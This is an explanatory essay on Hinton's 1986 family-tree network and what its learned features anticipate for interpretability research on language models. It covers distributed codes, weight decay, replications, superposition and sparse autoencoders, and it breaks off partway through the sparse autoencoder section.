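# What early family-tree networks anticipated about interpretability research on language models

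## What was the family-tree network, and what was it asked to learn?

The family-tree network is a small artificial neural network that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton trained at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. It answers questions about kinship in two invented families. Given a person and a relation, such as Colin and aunt, it identifies everyone who fits, in this case Colin's aunts. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) examined the units inside the trained network and reported that some had come to represent properties such as nationality and generation, which were not included in the training data.

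*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. The field now mainly studies language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The paper includes Hinton's work in the field's history, although that work is older than the field's name. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) put similar kinship questions, about mothers, daughters and granddaughters, to 11 language models. The largest of these has about 70 billion adjustable numbers, compared with around 600 in Hinton's network.

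### Units, weights and codes

A network of this kind consists of units, each of which holds a single number, its activity, and of connections between units, each of which has a weight. The units sit in layers. Activity enters at the input layer and passes upward, one layer at a time, to the output layer. The activity of unit j depends first on its total input,

x_j = Σ_i y_i w_ji,

where y_i is the activity of unit i in the layer below and w_ji is the weight on the connection from i to j. The logistic function, y_j = 1/(1 + e^(−x_j)), then squashes the total into the range between 0 and 1. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, also allow each unit a bias, a constant in the sum that makes the unit easier or harder to switch on and that the network learns like any other weight.

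The hidden units lie between the input and the output. The task specifies the inputs and outputs but not what the hidden units represent, so the learning procedure has to determine that. Without hidden units, a network can do surprisingly little. *Connectionist Learning Procedures* (Hinton, 1989) gives the standard example. If two input units connect directly to one output unit, no choice of weights and threshold will produce a 1 when the inputs match and a 0 when they differ.

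An item's representation is the pattern of activity that stands for it inside a network. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart call a representation local if each entity has its own unit, and distributed if each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns of many entities. Distributed representations are attractive because they generalize without extra mechanisms. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, it changes the weights leading out of the units that are active for chimpanzees. Many of the same units are active for gorillas, so the network also becomes more likely to output that gorillas like onions. This doesn't happen automatically in a local representation, where chimpanzees and gorillas have separate units.

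A code is local or distributed only relative to a particular set of concepts, and Hinton complained in 1989 that people kept missing this. If six units jointly represent Colin, the code is distributed with respect to people. If one of those units tracks only generation, the same code is also local with respect to generations.

### Two families of twelve

Hinton drew two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. In the English tree, Christopher and Penelope have two children, Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine have James and Jennifer. Victoria and James marry and have two children, Colin and Charlotte. Arthur's wife, Margaret, and Jennifer's husband, Charles, have no parents in the tree. In the Italian tree, Lucia and Marco take the places of Victoria and James, and Alfonso and Sophia take those of Colin and Charlotte.

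Twelve relations connect these people, six for male relatives (father, son, brother, husband, nephew and uncle) and six for female ones (mother, daughter, sister, wife, niece and aunt). Each fact is a triple of person, relation and person, such as (Colin, father, James). Many of the triples follow from others. In their lecture slides *Learning to predict the next word*, Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky point out that if Colin's father is James and his mother is Victoria, then James's wife is Victoria. Such regularities can be written as rules, such as "if y is the mother of x, and z is the husband of y, then z is the father of x." Finding these rules requires a hard search through a very large space of candidates, and the experiment tested whether a network could capture the same knowledge by adjusting weights. Hinton could keep a few true facts out of training and test the network on them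 afterwards, because they could be worked out from the remaining facts.

The number of facts depends on what one counts, and the literature gives two totals. Hinton counts 104, as do Rumelhart and colleagues, who call them triples. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) count 112 for trees of the same shape, though with different names for the Italians. Going through one family relation by relation shows why the totals differ.

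| Relations | Triples for each relation | Questions for each relation |
|---|---|---|
| father, mother, son, daughter | 6 | 6 |
| husband, wife | 5 | 5 |
| nephew, niece | 4 | 4 |
| brother, sister | 3 | 3 |
| uncle, aunt | 4 | 2 |
| One family in total | 56 | 52 |

The two trees contain 112 triples but only 104 questions, because some questions have two answers. Counting relatives by marriage, Colin and Charlotte each have two uncles, Arthur and Charles, and two aunts, Margaret and Jennifer. That makes eight triples but four questions, and the Italian tree has four matching questions. The archived dataset, Hinton's *Kinship* (1986), fits this reading. Its record lists 104 input-output pairs, and the task is to turn on the outputs for everyone who satisfies the relation and for nobody else. There are 24 × 12 = 288 ways to pair a person with a relation, and the other 184, such as Christopher's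 father or Colin's wife, have no answer in the trees.

So the "triples" in the 1986 papers are really questions. Holding out a question about aunts removes two triples at once.

### One question through the network

The network has five layers. The first has 24 input units for people, one per person, and 12 for relations, one per relation. Each of these two groups feeds its own group of six hidden units. Both groups of six feed a central layer of 12 units, which feeds a layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, again one per person. Every unit in a group connects to every unit in the group it feeds, so there are 144 + 72 + 144 + 72 + 144 = 576 weights, and biases would add 54 more parameters.

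Hinton's example is the question (Colin, aunt). The Colin unit and the aunt unit are set to 1, and the other 34 input units are set to 0. In this one-hot encoding, each person and each relationship has its own input unit. The total input to each of the six person units in the second layer is therefore just the weight from the Colin unit, plus any bias. Those six weights, after passing through the squashing function, are the network's entire representation of Colin as the subject of a question, so Hinton could read a diagram of the weights as a diagram of how the network represents each person. Six more numbers represent "aunt" in the same way.

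The central layer is the first to combine information about the person and the relation. It does this through what Hinton called micro-inferences, small rules that derive some features of the answer from some features of the inputs and hold across many facts. For instance, the father of an Italian is Italian, and the father of a middle-aged person is old. For the inputs "Colin" and "aunt", the useful rules would be that the answer is English, female and one generation above Colin. Margaret, Victoria and Jennifer all fit that description, but Victoria is Colin's mother, so the network needs at least one further distinction to exclude her. The six units of the fourth layer then have to form a single pattern that turns on the outputs for Margaret and Jennifer and leaves the other 22 off.

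The narrow layers are deliberate. Six units are too few for a local code, which would give each of the 24 people a separate unit, and Hinton wrote in 1989 that this forces the network to use distributed patterns. Six are still more than enough to tell the people apart, since five on-off units could distinguish 32 people and these units also take values in between. The bottleneck therefore doesn't require the units to represent generation or nationality. Hinton called the choice of the rest of the layout "somewhat arbitrary". He would have preferred a network that could complete a triple from any two of its terms, but settled for this one because the larger version would have learned more slowly.

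### The training recipe

Hinton held out four questions and trained the network on the other 100. He started from small random weights between −0.3 and +0.3, since two units with identical connections and identical weights would never become different. The error over a full sweep through the training questions is

E = ½ Σ_c Σ_j (y_jc − d_jc)²,

where y_jc is the activity of output unit j on question c and d_jc is its target. The target was 0.8 for people who belong in the answer and 0.2 for people who don't, and any activity beyond those marks counted as perfect. Targets of 1 and 0 would have caused trouble, because the logistic function reaches 1 only for an infinite total input and the weights would have grown without limit. An activity of 0.8 takes a total input of about 1.4.

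Backpropagation is the procedure that works out how E would change with each weight. It runs the network forward on a question and then works back down from the top using the chain rule:

1. For an output unit that misses its mark, the error changes with the unit's activity at the rate y − d.
2. Multiplying by the slope of the logistic function, y(1 − y), gives the rate for the unit's total input, ∂E/∂x_j.
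3. Multiplying that by the activity y_i at the lower end of a connection gives the rate for the weight, ∂E/∂w_ji.
4. A hidden unit has no target. Its rate is the sum, over all the units it feeds, of ∂E/∂x_j times the connecting weight, and steps 2 and 3 then apply to it as well.

The inputs are one-hot, so Colin's input unit has an activity of zero when the question is about Charlotte. Under the third step, an error on that question therefore does not change Colin's own six weights. What the network learns from Charlotte can affect its answers about Colin only through the weights that everyone shares, which are those from the relation units and those above the second layer.

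After each sweep, Hinton changed every weight by

Δw(t) = −ε ∂E/∂w(t) + α Δw(t−1).

The last term is momentum, which carries over part of the previous change. He compared the effect to a ball bearing that rolls down a surface inside a thick liquid. For the first 20 sweeps ε was 0.005 and α was 0.5; after that they were 0.01 and 0.9. The whole run took 1,500 sweeps. (The dataset record says 500, but the paper is the better authority.)

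Hinton also used weight decay, shrinking each weight by 0.2 percent after every change, to make the weights easier to interpret, he said. Over 1,500 sweeps, a weight that did nothing to reduce the error would shrink to about a twentieth of its size, so a weight stays large only if the error gradient keeps pushing it back up. The network could fit the training questions without decay, reaching negligible error in 573 sweeps. Hinton had thus prepared his network for inspection, which matters when comparing his diagrams with the inside of a much larger model. He also noted that decay sometimes splits one function between two nearly identical units. This happens because decay penalizes the sum of squared weights, and two weights of size w/2 incur a smaller penalty than one of size w.

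### Why the held-out questions are hard

Suppose (Colin, aunt) is one of the held-out questions. The correct answer is Margaret and Jennifer. A method that relied on direct correlations would look at how often each input unit and each output unit had been on together. In training, the Colin unit appears with father, mother, sister and uncle, and the correct outputs are James, Victoria, Charlotte, Arthur and Charles. Margaret and Jennifer are off every time, so the Colin unit correlates negatively with the right answer. Hinton makes this point about all his test cases. The aunt unit appears with Margaret and Jennifer once, in the question about Charlotte, but with the Italian aunts Gina and Angela twice, in the questions about Alfonso and Sophia. The method's best guess for Colin's aunts would therefore be Gina and Angela.

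A better answer has to combine facts. For example, Colin and Charlotte have the same parents, so an aunt of one is an aunt of the other, but no single input-output pair contains that information. Hinton's network still answered most of its held-out questions correctly.

Hinton used one-hot inputs to remove any cues about what the people were like. In ordinary life, the properties that matter for kinship are often visible, and Hinton mentions that being male goes with hairiness and size. A network given such details could use them to identify a person's sex without learning it from the relations. With one-hot inputs, every pair of people is equally similar, and nothing about the Colin unit marks him as young, English or male. Hinton compared this to words, whose form usually reveals little about their meaning. He also wanted the network to find the patterns itself, because earlier demonstrations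 of sensible generalization had depended on experimenters choosing similar patterns for similar concepts.

If nationality appears in the hidden units, it seems the network can only have learned it from the record of who is related to whom. Hinton did supply some structure, though. He divided each question into a person and a relation in advance, and he invented a world in which no English person is related to any Italian, so nationality could be inferred from the family relationships.

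### From family trees to language models

A language model is a network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. As Qin and colleagues describe it, the model divides the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), starts with a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and updates these vectors through a sequence of layers. The vector at a given position in the text and a given layer is called an activation vector, and Colin's six activities are a small example.

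The slides by Hinton and colleagues use the family trees to introduce next-word prediction. "Colin has-aunt" is in effect a short text with its last word missing. The slides then turn to an early neural language model by Yoshua Bengio, which is designed much like the 1986 network: each word's index selects a learned distributed code, hidden units combine the codes, and the output layer has a unit for every possible next word. Hinton's network stores the family facts in its weights during training, whereas Qin and colleagues state two relationships in the prompt and ask about a third that follows from them. They also tested their models with random three-letter strings in place of English names, a precaution similar to Hinton's use of bare inputs.

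Nobody can read thousands of units by eye as Hinton read six, so researchers often train a probe. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes a probe as an auxiliary predictor, often linear, that decodes a labelled property from an internal vector. For instance, a probe might learn to predict each person's generation from that person's activation vector. Success shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, a limitation that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) stresses. The word "feature" has a weak and a strong sense for the same reason. In the weak sense, a feature is any property of the input that one can read from a representation. Barez and colleagues use the strong sense, which requires the activity both to predict the concept and to make a causal difference to what the model does.

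Six claims connect the family-tree network with current work on language models:

- Networks develop features that people can read, such as generation, without anyone supplying them.
- When two domains have the same shape, as the English and Italian families do, a network represents their matching members with one shared code.
- A relation is a simple map between vectors. Multiplying Colin's vector by a matrix for "aunt", say, should give a result close to the vectors for Margaret and Jennifer.
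- A network that has learned some facts can infer others that it never met in training.
- Networks represent the role a person fills, such as mother or daughter, separately from who the person is. Hinton wired the roles in by hand, and a language model has no such wiring.
- The features that researchers find are ones the network uses to produce its answers.

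## What did Hinton find inside the network, and how good was the evidence?

The claim that networks develop readable features began with a diagram of the 144 weights connecting the 24 person inputs to the six person units. Hinton drew one panel for each unit, with a rectangle for each person. White rectangles are positive weights, black ones are negative, and the area shows the size of the weight. The English people are in the top row of each panel, and each Italian is directly below the matching English person, so Alfonso is below Colin. A unit that separates the nationalities therefore has one colour in the top row and the other in the bottom row, while a unit that ignores nationality has the same pattern in both rows.

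### What the six panels contained

Unit 1 mainly separates the English from the Italians, and Hinton wrote that the activity of most other units does not depend on nationality. Unit 2 encodes generation, with an intermediate level of activity for the middle generation. Unit 6 encodes which branch of the family a person belongs to. None of these properties appears in the training questions, and nobody specified generation as a useful feature with three values.

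Units 3, 4 and 5 got no label, but the network probably needed at least one of them. If Margaret counts as part of her husband's branch, she and Victoria are both English, second-generation and in the same branch. But Margaret's husband is Arthur and Victoria's is James, so the network must use something beyond the three labels to distinguish the two women.

The labels are verbal judgements. Hinton gave no number for how closely a unit's weights fit its label. He also didn't define the family tree's branches, and it isn't obvious which branch Colin and Charlotte belong to, because they descend from both founding couples.

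### Why no person unit coded sex

No person unit represented sex, even though half of the relation terms differ from the other half only in sex. Hinton later suggested that this was "probably" because each of the 12 relation terms already fixes the sex of the answer. For example, anyone's aunt is female. One of the six relation units did nothing except predict the sex of the answer.

The family trees support this explanation more strongly than Hinton spelled out. The questions about Christopher concern his wife, son and daughter, and those about Penelope concern her husband, son and daughter. They have the same son and daughter, and nobody asks for Christopher's husband or Penelope's wife. The network could therefore give them the same six activities and still answer every question about both. The same is true of Colin and Charlotte.

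A relation such as "spouse" would end this arrangement. Christopher's spouse is Penelope and Penelope's is Christopher, so a network that assigned them identical codes would give the same answer for both and get one wrong. Hinton remarked that relations like spouse would have created more pressure to encode the person's sex, but he didn't report training a network with one. He could have tested his explanation by replacing "husband" and "wife" with "spouse" and retraining, which should have made sex appear in the person units. "Sibling" should have the same effect, since every pair of siblings in these trees is a brother and a sister. "Parent" would make a good control, because Colin and Charlotte have the same two parents and the network would gain nothing by telling them apart. If sex appeared with "parent" as well, that would be evidence against his explanation.

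*Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* (Piercey and Dawson, 1999) offers a partial parallel from a later variant of the network, trained with six families and 312 questions. All 156 questions with a male answer produced activity in a single narrow band of one hidden unit, and the questions with a female answer fell into other bands. But the output code had a unit for sex, so the network had to work out the sex of the answer. The input code also stated each person's sex, so the experiment can't show whether a network would leave that information out.

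### Describing a unit by a set of people

Saying that a unit "means" old raises the question of whether the network understands what old is. Hinton proposed avoiding this question by listing the people for whom the unit is active instead of assigning the unit a meaning. Each unit then divides the 24 people into two groups, and learning becomes a search for divisions that make the regularities of the domain easy to express. There are 2²³ (about 8.4 million) such divisions, and very few have a name in English.

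Describing a unit by the set of people who turn it on makes its label checkable, because researchers can agree on that set even if they disagree about whether the unit understands age. But a unit with intermediate activity doesn't divide people cleanly. Hinton called the clean division "just a useful idealisation", and his own unit 2, which has three levels, doesn't fit it. One set can also match several descriptions. In these family trees, the English people are exactly the people connected to Christopher by blood or marriage. The network had no information about countries, so the second description is closer to what it could have learned, even though "nationality" became the usual label.

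Some useful sets have no short description. In Piercey and Dawson's network, two of the six hidden units cleanly coded which family a question was about. The other four responded to sets of questions with no obvious connection. For instance, one band of one unit covered three questions in each family: the husband of one second-generation woman, the wife of one second-generation man and the brother of another woman. Together the four units identified a position in the tree, though none did so alone. Piercey and Dawson call this coarse coding. A researcher who looked only for sets that are easy to name would have understood two of the units and might have dismissed the rest as noise.

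### How much of the picture came from weight decay?

The published diagram shows the network after 1,500 sweeps with weight decay, which Hinton added to make the weights easier to interpret. He published no diagram from the 573-sweep run without decay, so readers can't separate the effect of decay from the effect of the 927 extra sweeps.

Weight decay made the diagram easier to read partly by shrinking idle weights, which doesn't change what the network does. An idle weight that started at 0.3 would end near 0.015 under Hinton's decay, but would stay at 0.3 without it.

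The more worrying possibility is that weight decay changed which solution the network learned. Many sets of weights can answer the same questions, and decay favours those with small weights. If each unit also tracks a single feature in those solutions, then decay, which Hinton used to make the weights easier to interpret, partly produced the tidy units he found.

*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proved that units in simple linear networks end up tracking one factor each if their activity can't go below zero and the network keeps total activity low. Suppose two independent factors each range from −a to a. A unit that tracks 0.8 of one minus 0.6 of the other can dip to −1.4a, so it needs a constant baseline of 1.4a to avoid going below zero. A unit that tracks just one factor, with the same variance, needs a baseline of only a. Activity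 is measured by its average square, so the baseline adds 1.96a² for the mixed unit and a² for the single-factor unit. In their simulations, the researchers also penalized large weights, because a network could otherwise shrink its activity and compensate with larger weights. When they dropped any one of these constraints, the units stayed mixed.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, measured the effect of decay directly. They generated data from five underlying factors, scrambled the factors with a fixed network, and trained a second network with five non-negative units to classify the results. Their score is the average correlation between each factor and its best-matching unit, so a score of 1 means one unit per factor. Without decay, only 3 of 10 runs reached 0.90 within a million updates. At decay settings of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, the counts were 7, 9 and 10. Yet a weighted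 combination of the units recovered the factors almost perfectly even without decay. Decay had changed how the network spread the information over its units, and the information was there either way. (Whether to look for features in single units or in such combinations is a dispute of its own.)

It's hard to say how far this result applies to Hinton's 1986 network. His logistic units can't go below zero, which fits the theory. But a logistic unit with no input has an activity of 0.5, so weight decay pulls its activity towards 0.5 rather than zero, and Hinton didn't penalize activity. Zhou and Klindt used exactly as many units as factors, and their factors were never negative. When they flipped the factors' signs at random half of the time, the score fell to about 0.05, even with decay. Decay may well have helped nationality settle into a single unit, but these results can't show how much.

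Choices other than decay also favoured a readable result. The notes to *family_trees* (2023), a teaching simulation of the same task, attribute the more systematic codes in Hinton's model to its few hidden units and very long training. The simulation has larger layers and learns within 20 to 50 sweeps, and the notes describe its arrangement of people as "not totally systematic".

### When decay splits a feature

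Decay can also make a network harder to read, because it sometimes splits one job between two similar units. Hinton put the reason as an inequality, in which w is the weight that a single unit would need:

(0.5w)² + (0.5w)² < w².

With w = 4, the penalty is 16 for a single weight and 4 + 4 = 8 for two weights of 2, so splitting the weight equally halves the penalty.

That sum covers only one layer of weights, but a second unit needs both incoming and outgoing weights. Whittington and colleagues did the fuller calculation for a network without a squashing function. In their calculation, splitting a unit into four copies, each with half the activity and half the outgoing weight, changes neither the output nor the total penalty.

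The logistic function breaks the tie in Hinton's favour. Suppose a nationality unit has a weight of +4 from an English person, −4 from an Italian, and an outgoing weight of 4. Counting one incoming and one outgoing weight, the penalty is 16 + 16 = 32. The unit's activity is 0.98 for English people and 0.02 for Italians, so it passes on a difference of 0.96 × 4, or about 3.9. If two units replace it, with every weight reduced to 2.83 in size, the penalty is still 4 × 8 = 32. Together, though, they pass on a difference of about 5.0, because neither is pushed so far into the flat part of the curve. Decay therefore rewards duplicating a strongly driven unit. Near-identical panels are easy to spot among six, but near-identical units would be much harder to find among thousands, and a researcher could easily count one feature as two.

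### What Hinton didn't check

Hinton reported no comparison with an untrained network. This matters less than it might seem for the person units, because a clean nationality unit is very unlikely to arise by chance. Before training, each person's weight to a unit is random and equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance that all 12 English people get one sign and all 12 Italians the other is 2 in 2²⁴, or 1 in 8.4 million. Even if he had accepted any of a hundred labels on any of six units, the chance of a perfect match would be about 1 in 14,000. The calculation is less useful for "branch", where it isn't clear what would count as a perfect match.

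In *family_trees*, students compare trained weights with random ones. This comparison matters more higher up in the network, because the central layer has a fair amount of structure before any learning. Two questions about aunts share an input unit, so they produce similar activity whatever the weights are. A researcher who looked only at the trained network could mistake that similarity for something learned.

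The two 1986 papers also report no intervention on the network's hidden units. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that the network generalizes correctly "because" its hidden features capture the structure of the task. One could test this causal claim by setting unit 1 to its Italian value when asking the network for Colin's aunts. If the nationality label is right, the answer should move from Margaret and Jennifer towards Gina and Angela. The network's layout partly makes up for the missing test, since all information about the person in the question passes through six units. If only unit 1 separates the nationalities, the network can't get the nationality of its answer right without using that unit. This reasoning doesn't extend to generation or branch, because Hinton didn't rule out that other units also encode those.

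Hinton trained the network twice, from different random weights, and published the person weights from only one run. He gave test scores for both runs but didn't say whether both had a nationality unit. A feature that turns up in every run is better evidence about the task than one that turns up occasionally, which might depend on the starting weights.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

The most detailed recent attempt is *Family trees / kinship task* by cybertronai, a group that publishes code on GitHub. It is part of a catalogue of small re-implementations of Hinton's problems. Teams of AI agents built the catalogue, and cybertronai released it in May 2026. The network has the same layers as Hinton's but differs in many other ways.

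| | Hinton | cybertronai |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | logistic, from 0 to 1 | tanh, from −1 to 1 |
| Error measure | squared error | cross-entropy |
| Weight decay | 0.2 percent per change | none |
| Sweeps | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| Parents of Colin and Charlotte | James and Victoria | Arthur and Margaret |
| Questions trained on and held out | 100 and 4 | 96 and 4 |
| Passing a test question | right answers above 0.5, everyone else below | top-scoring person is a right answer |
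| Runs | 2 | 10 |
| Average test score | 3.5 of 4 | 1.9 of 4 |

Cross-entropy treats the outputs as probabilities that add up to 1 and penalizes the network for putting too little on the right answers.

Six of the ten runs learned all their training questions, and the other four stalled between 30 and 90 percent. cybertronai then examined one successful run in detail. Nationality, generation and branch were all visible in its person layer, each across two or three units. Three units separated English from Italian, two tracked generation in opposite directions, and three distinguished the branches. Two of the branch units also separated the nationalities.

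This confirms that the three features can emerge in a network of this shape, but it doesn't show that Hinton's tidier units were a fluke. Tanh units can go negative, and cybertronai used no decay, so one would expect mixed units here by Whittington and colleagues' reasoning. The 6 out of 10 figure counts runs that learned the training questions, not how often a nationality unit appears.

cybertronai's comparison of its test scores with Hinton's is wrong. It gives Hinton's result as 2 out of 4 and calls its own average of 1.9 a faithful match, but Hinton reported 4 out of 4 in one run and 3 out of 4 in the other. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) gives the same two scores. The gap is wider than the averages suggest, because Hinton's criterion was stricter. His network had to name both of Colin's aunts and nobody else, while cybertronai's could pass by ranking one of them first. However, cybertronai's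 average includes the four runs that never finished learning.

In cybertronai's replication, logistic hidden units left the person weights stuck near their random starting values, which raises a fair question about whether the original recipe works reliably. The slope of the logistic function is at most 0.25, so an error signal passing back through four layers can shrink to 0.25⁴, or about 0.004, of its size. cybertronai wondered whether Hinton had changed the weights after every question, but his paper describes adding up the gradient over all 100 questions before each change. It also gives the learning rates, so someone could run the recipe as written.

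*Learning by back-propagating*, a smaller project by jerryy33, also rebuilt the network. It found units for nationality and noisier ones for generation, along with some weights that made no sense and some units that responded to several concepts. Nationality is thus the feature found most consistently across these attempts, though neither project counted how often any feature recurs. cybertronai's network trains in about two seconds on a laptop. At that speed, training it a thousand times with weight decay and a thousand times without, to get such a count, would take a little over an hour.

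## Is a feature carried by one unit or by a direction across many?

Hinton could label three of his six person units because the network encoded nationality, generation and branch mostly in one unit each. The task didn't require this, and a network can also spread generation over several units, none of which tracks it alone. A researcher who inspects the units one at a time will then miss it. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to look for a feature in single units or in directions, which are weighted combinations of units.

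### The case for each kind of code

In the 1980s this was mainly a question about how to build networks. A designer could give each concept its own unit (a local code) or represent it as a pattern across all the units. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton and colleagues favoured patterns but conceded that a local code is easier to understand, because the network's connections match the structure of its knowledge. It also seems easier to attach a name such as "Colin" to one unit than to a pattern across six. But Hinton and colleagues warned that this feeling of understanding can be an illusion if the network's behaviour depends on the whole pattern of interacting units.

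Besides the automatic generalization from chimpanzees to gorillas, an early argument for distributed codes was capacity, since a group of units can form many more patterns than it has units. Another was that a unit conveys the most information when it is on half the time. A nationality unit that is simply on or off, and on for half of the 24 people, conveys one bit about which person is present, while a unit reserved for one person conveys about a quarter of a bit.

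Learning a new concept is also easier with a distributed code. A local code needs a spare unit that already has the right connections. Suppose a network has a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others. The chance that at least one unit connects to all six units in a particular set is about one in a million. With a distributed code, the network can form a new pattern over its existing units by adjusting many weights slightly.

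Distributed codes also withstand damage better. Hinton and colleagues trained a network with 20 intermediate units to map 20 written words to patterns of meaning, and it was right 99.9 percent of the time. After they removed one intermediate unit, it failed in 140 of 10,000 tests, and in 83 of those it produced the exact meaning of another word. A network with one unit per word would have lost one of the 20 words completely.

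### Coarse coding

Hinton and colleagues showed that broad, overlapping units can record information more precisely than narrow, separate ones. Suppose 100 units have to record the position of a dot in a square. A local code divides the square into a 10-by-10 grid, with one unit per cell, so a dot that moves straight across produces 10 different codes. If each unit instead covers a randomly placed circle with a radius of a fifth of the square's width, the dot's path crosses about 40 circles. The code changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a circle, so it changes about 80 times, ignoring the edges of the square. The pattern across the units is therefore about eight times as precise as the grid, even though each circle covers a larger area than a grid cell.

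In general, with n units, zones of radius r and k dimensions, the accuracy a follows

a ∝ n r^(k−1),

while a local code's accuracy grows only with the kth root of n. In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate.

The same idea works for people. Each unit stands for a set of people, and the pattern of active units identifies Colin as the only person who belongs to all of their sets. Piercey and Dawson's four hard-to-name units worked like this. According to Hinton and colleagues, a set is good if belonging to it implies something about membership in other sets. Sets based on nationality meet this test because an Italian's father is also Italian.

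Coarse coding works only when few items are present at once, because several items close together activate the same units and the code can't separate them. It also makes it hard to give similar items very different effects, since they activate many of the same units.

### The same code, rotated

A small example shows why a feature need not have its own unit. Take four people whose generation and branch are both clear. Let generation g be +1 for a grandparent and −1 for a parent, and let branch b be +1 for Christopher's side and −1 for Andrew's. The first code has one unit for g and one for b. The second rotates the first by 45 degrees:

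unit 1 = (g − b)/√2, unit 2 = (g + b)/√2.

| Person | Generation unit | Branch unit | Rotated unit 1 | Rotated unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christopher | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1.41 |
| Andrew | +1 | −1 | +1.41 | 0 |
| Victoria | −1 | +1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| James | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

Rotated unit 1 is high for Andrew, low for Victoria and zero for the other two people, so it has no sensible label. But the two rotated units always sum to √2 times g, so together they still encode generation, along a direction that weights them equally.

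The next layer can use either code. Suppose one of its units should receive an input of 3g. In the first code, this takes a weight of 3 on the generation unit and 0 on the branch unit. In the rotated code, it takes a weight of 2.12 on each. Christopher then gives 2.12 × (0 + 1.41) = 3 and Victoria gives −3, the same inputs as in the first code. This works for any set of weights W. If R is the rotation matrix and x the original activity, replacing W with WRᵀ undoes the rotation, because WRᵀRx = Wx.

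Weight decay doesn't favour either set of outgoing weights, since 3² + 0² and 2.12² + 2.12² both equal 9. Only something that acts on units individually can favour the readable code. One example is the rule, used in Whittington and colleagues' proof, that no unit's activity may fall below zero.

Hinton's person layer could have used a rotated code, with generation and branch each spread across several of its six units. Because the inputs are one-hot, each person has separate weights into the layer, so the six activities for that person can take any values between 0 and 1. The network could shrink and shift the rotated values to fit that range, and the next layer's weights and biases could compensate. The network would then have given the same answers, but Hinton's diagram would have shown no single unit for generation or branch.

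### From single units to whole patterns

Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg built NETtalk, a network that pronounces English text. It takes in seven letters at a time and gives the sound of the middle one. In *Learning and Representation in Connectionist Models* (1988), they examined a version with 80 hidden units that was 95 percent accurate on 1,000 common words. About a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for any given input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most were involved in more than one pronunciation pattern.

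So they compared patterns of activity across all the hidden units. They listed 79 letter-sound pairings, such as hard c and soft c, and averaged each hidden unit's activity over every occurrence of each pairing. This gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers each. A clustering procedure then merged the closest vectors into groups, and those groups into larger ones, to form a tree. The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. It next divided the vowels by letter, but it grouped the consonants by similarity of sound.

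An untrained network would probably group some letter-sound pairings by letter too, because hard and soft c activate the same input unit. The split between vowels and consonants is better evidence of learning, since the input code gives each letter its own unit and doesn't mark which letters are vowels.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks that had started from different random weights. The final weights were completely different, but the clustering trees were the same apart from some details. Rotation could have produced this result, because clustering depends only on the distances between vectors, and rotation doesn't change them. In both codes in the example above, Christopher is 2 from Victoria and 2.83 from James. A simpler possibility is that the three networks had similar units in a different order, and the trees don't show which explanation is right.

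Clustering also ignores how the rest of the network uses the activity. A hidden unit can be very active and still have little effect if its outgoing weight is small. Sanger introduced contribution analysis in 1989 to deal with this. *Analyzing cross connected networks* (Shultz and Elman, 1994) defines a contribution as the activity of the sending unit multiplied by its weight to the output unit. In the rotated code above, an output unit that computes 3g gets its entire input from unit 2 for Christopher and from unit 1 for Andrew, so neither unit alone carries generation.

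Sanger calculated how much each hidden unit in a small version of NETtalk contributed to each output unit for each input. He then took slices of this array and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of numbers varies most. The slice for one output unit showed how the hidden units jointly drove it, and the slice for one hidden unit showed which outputs it contributed to. The method could therefore describe responsibilities held by one hidden unit as well as those spread across many. Shultz and Elman extended it to networks in which some inputs connect directly to outputs, where the hidden units show only part of what the network has learned.

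### More features than units

A rotation can always put two features back on two units. That stops working when a network has more features than units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 that networks do represent more features than they have units, which they called superposition. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

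x = Σ_j a_j f_j,

where x is an activation vector with n numbers, f_j is the direction for feature j, and a_j is the strength of that feature. There are many more features than n, but for any one input nearly all the strengths are zero.

Three features can share two units, for instance, if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). We can read a feature by multiplying each unit's activity by the matching number in the feature's direction, adding the results and treating negative totals as zero. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three totals are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the readings are correct. If the first two are active at that strength, each has a reading of 0.5, which is weaker but still identifies them. If all three are active, their directions cancel out and both units are at zero. Much like coarse coding, superposition therefore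 works only if few features are active at once.

Under superposition, a single unit responds to several unrelated features, and rotating the code can't separate them. Clustering would still show which inputs produce similar activation patterns, but it wouldn't identify the direction that carries each feature.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to recover those directions. It takes an activation vector from a language model, passes it through a very wide hidden layer and tries to reproduce the vector at its output. The units in the hidden layer are called latents. For an activation vector of 2,304 numbers, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents. The basic version calculates

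z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where z holds the activities of the latents, x̂ is the reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

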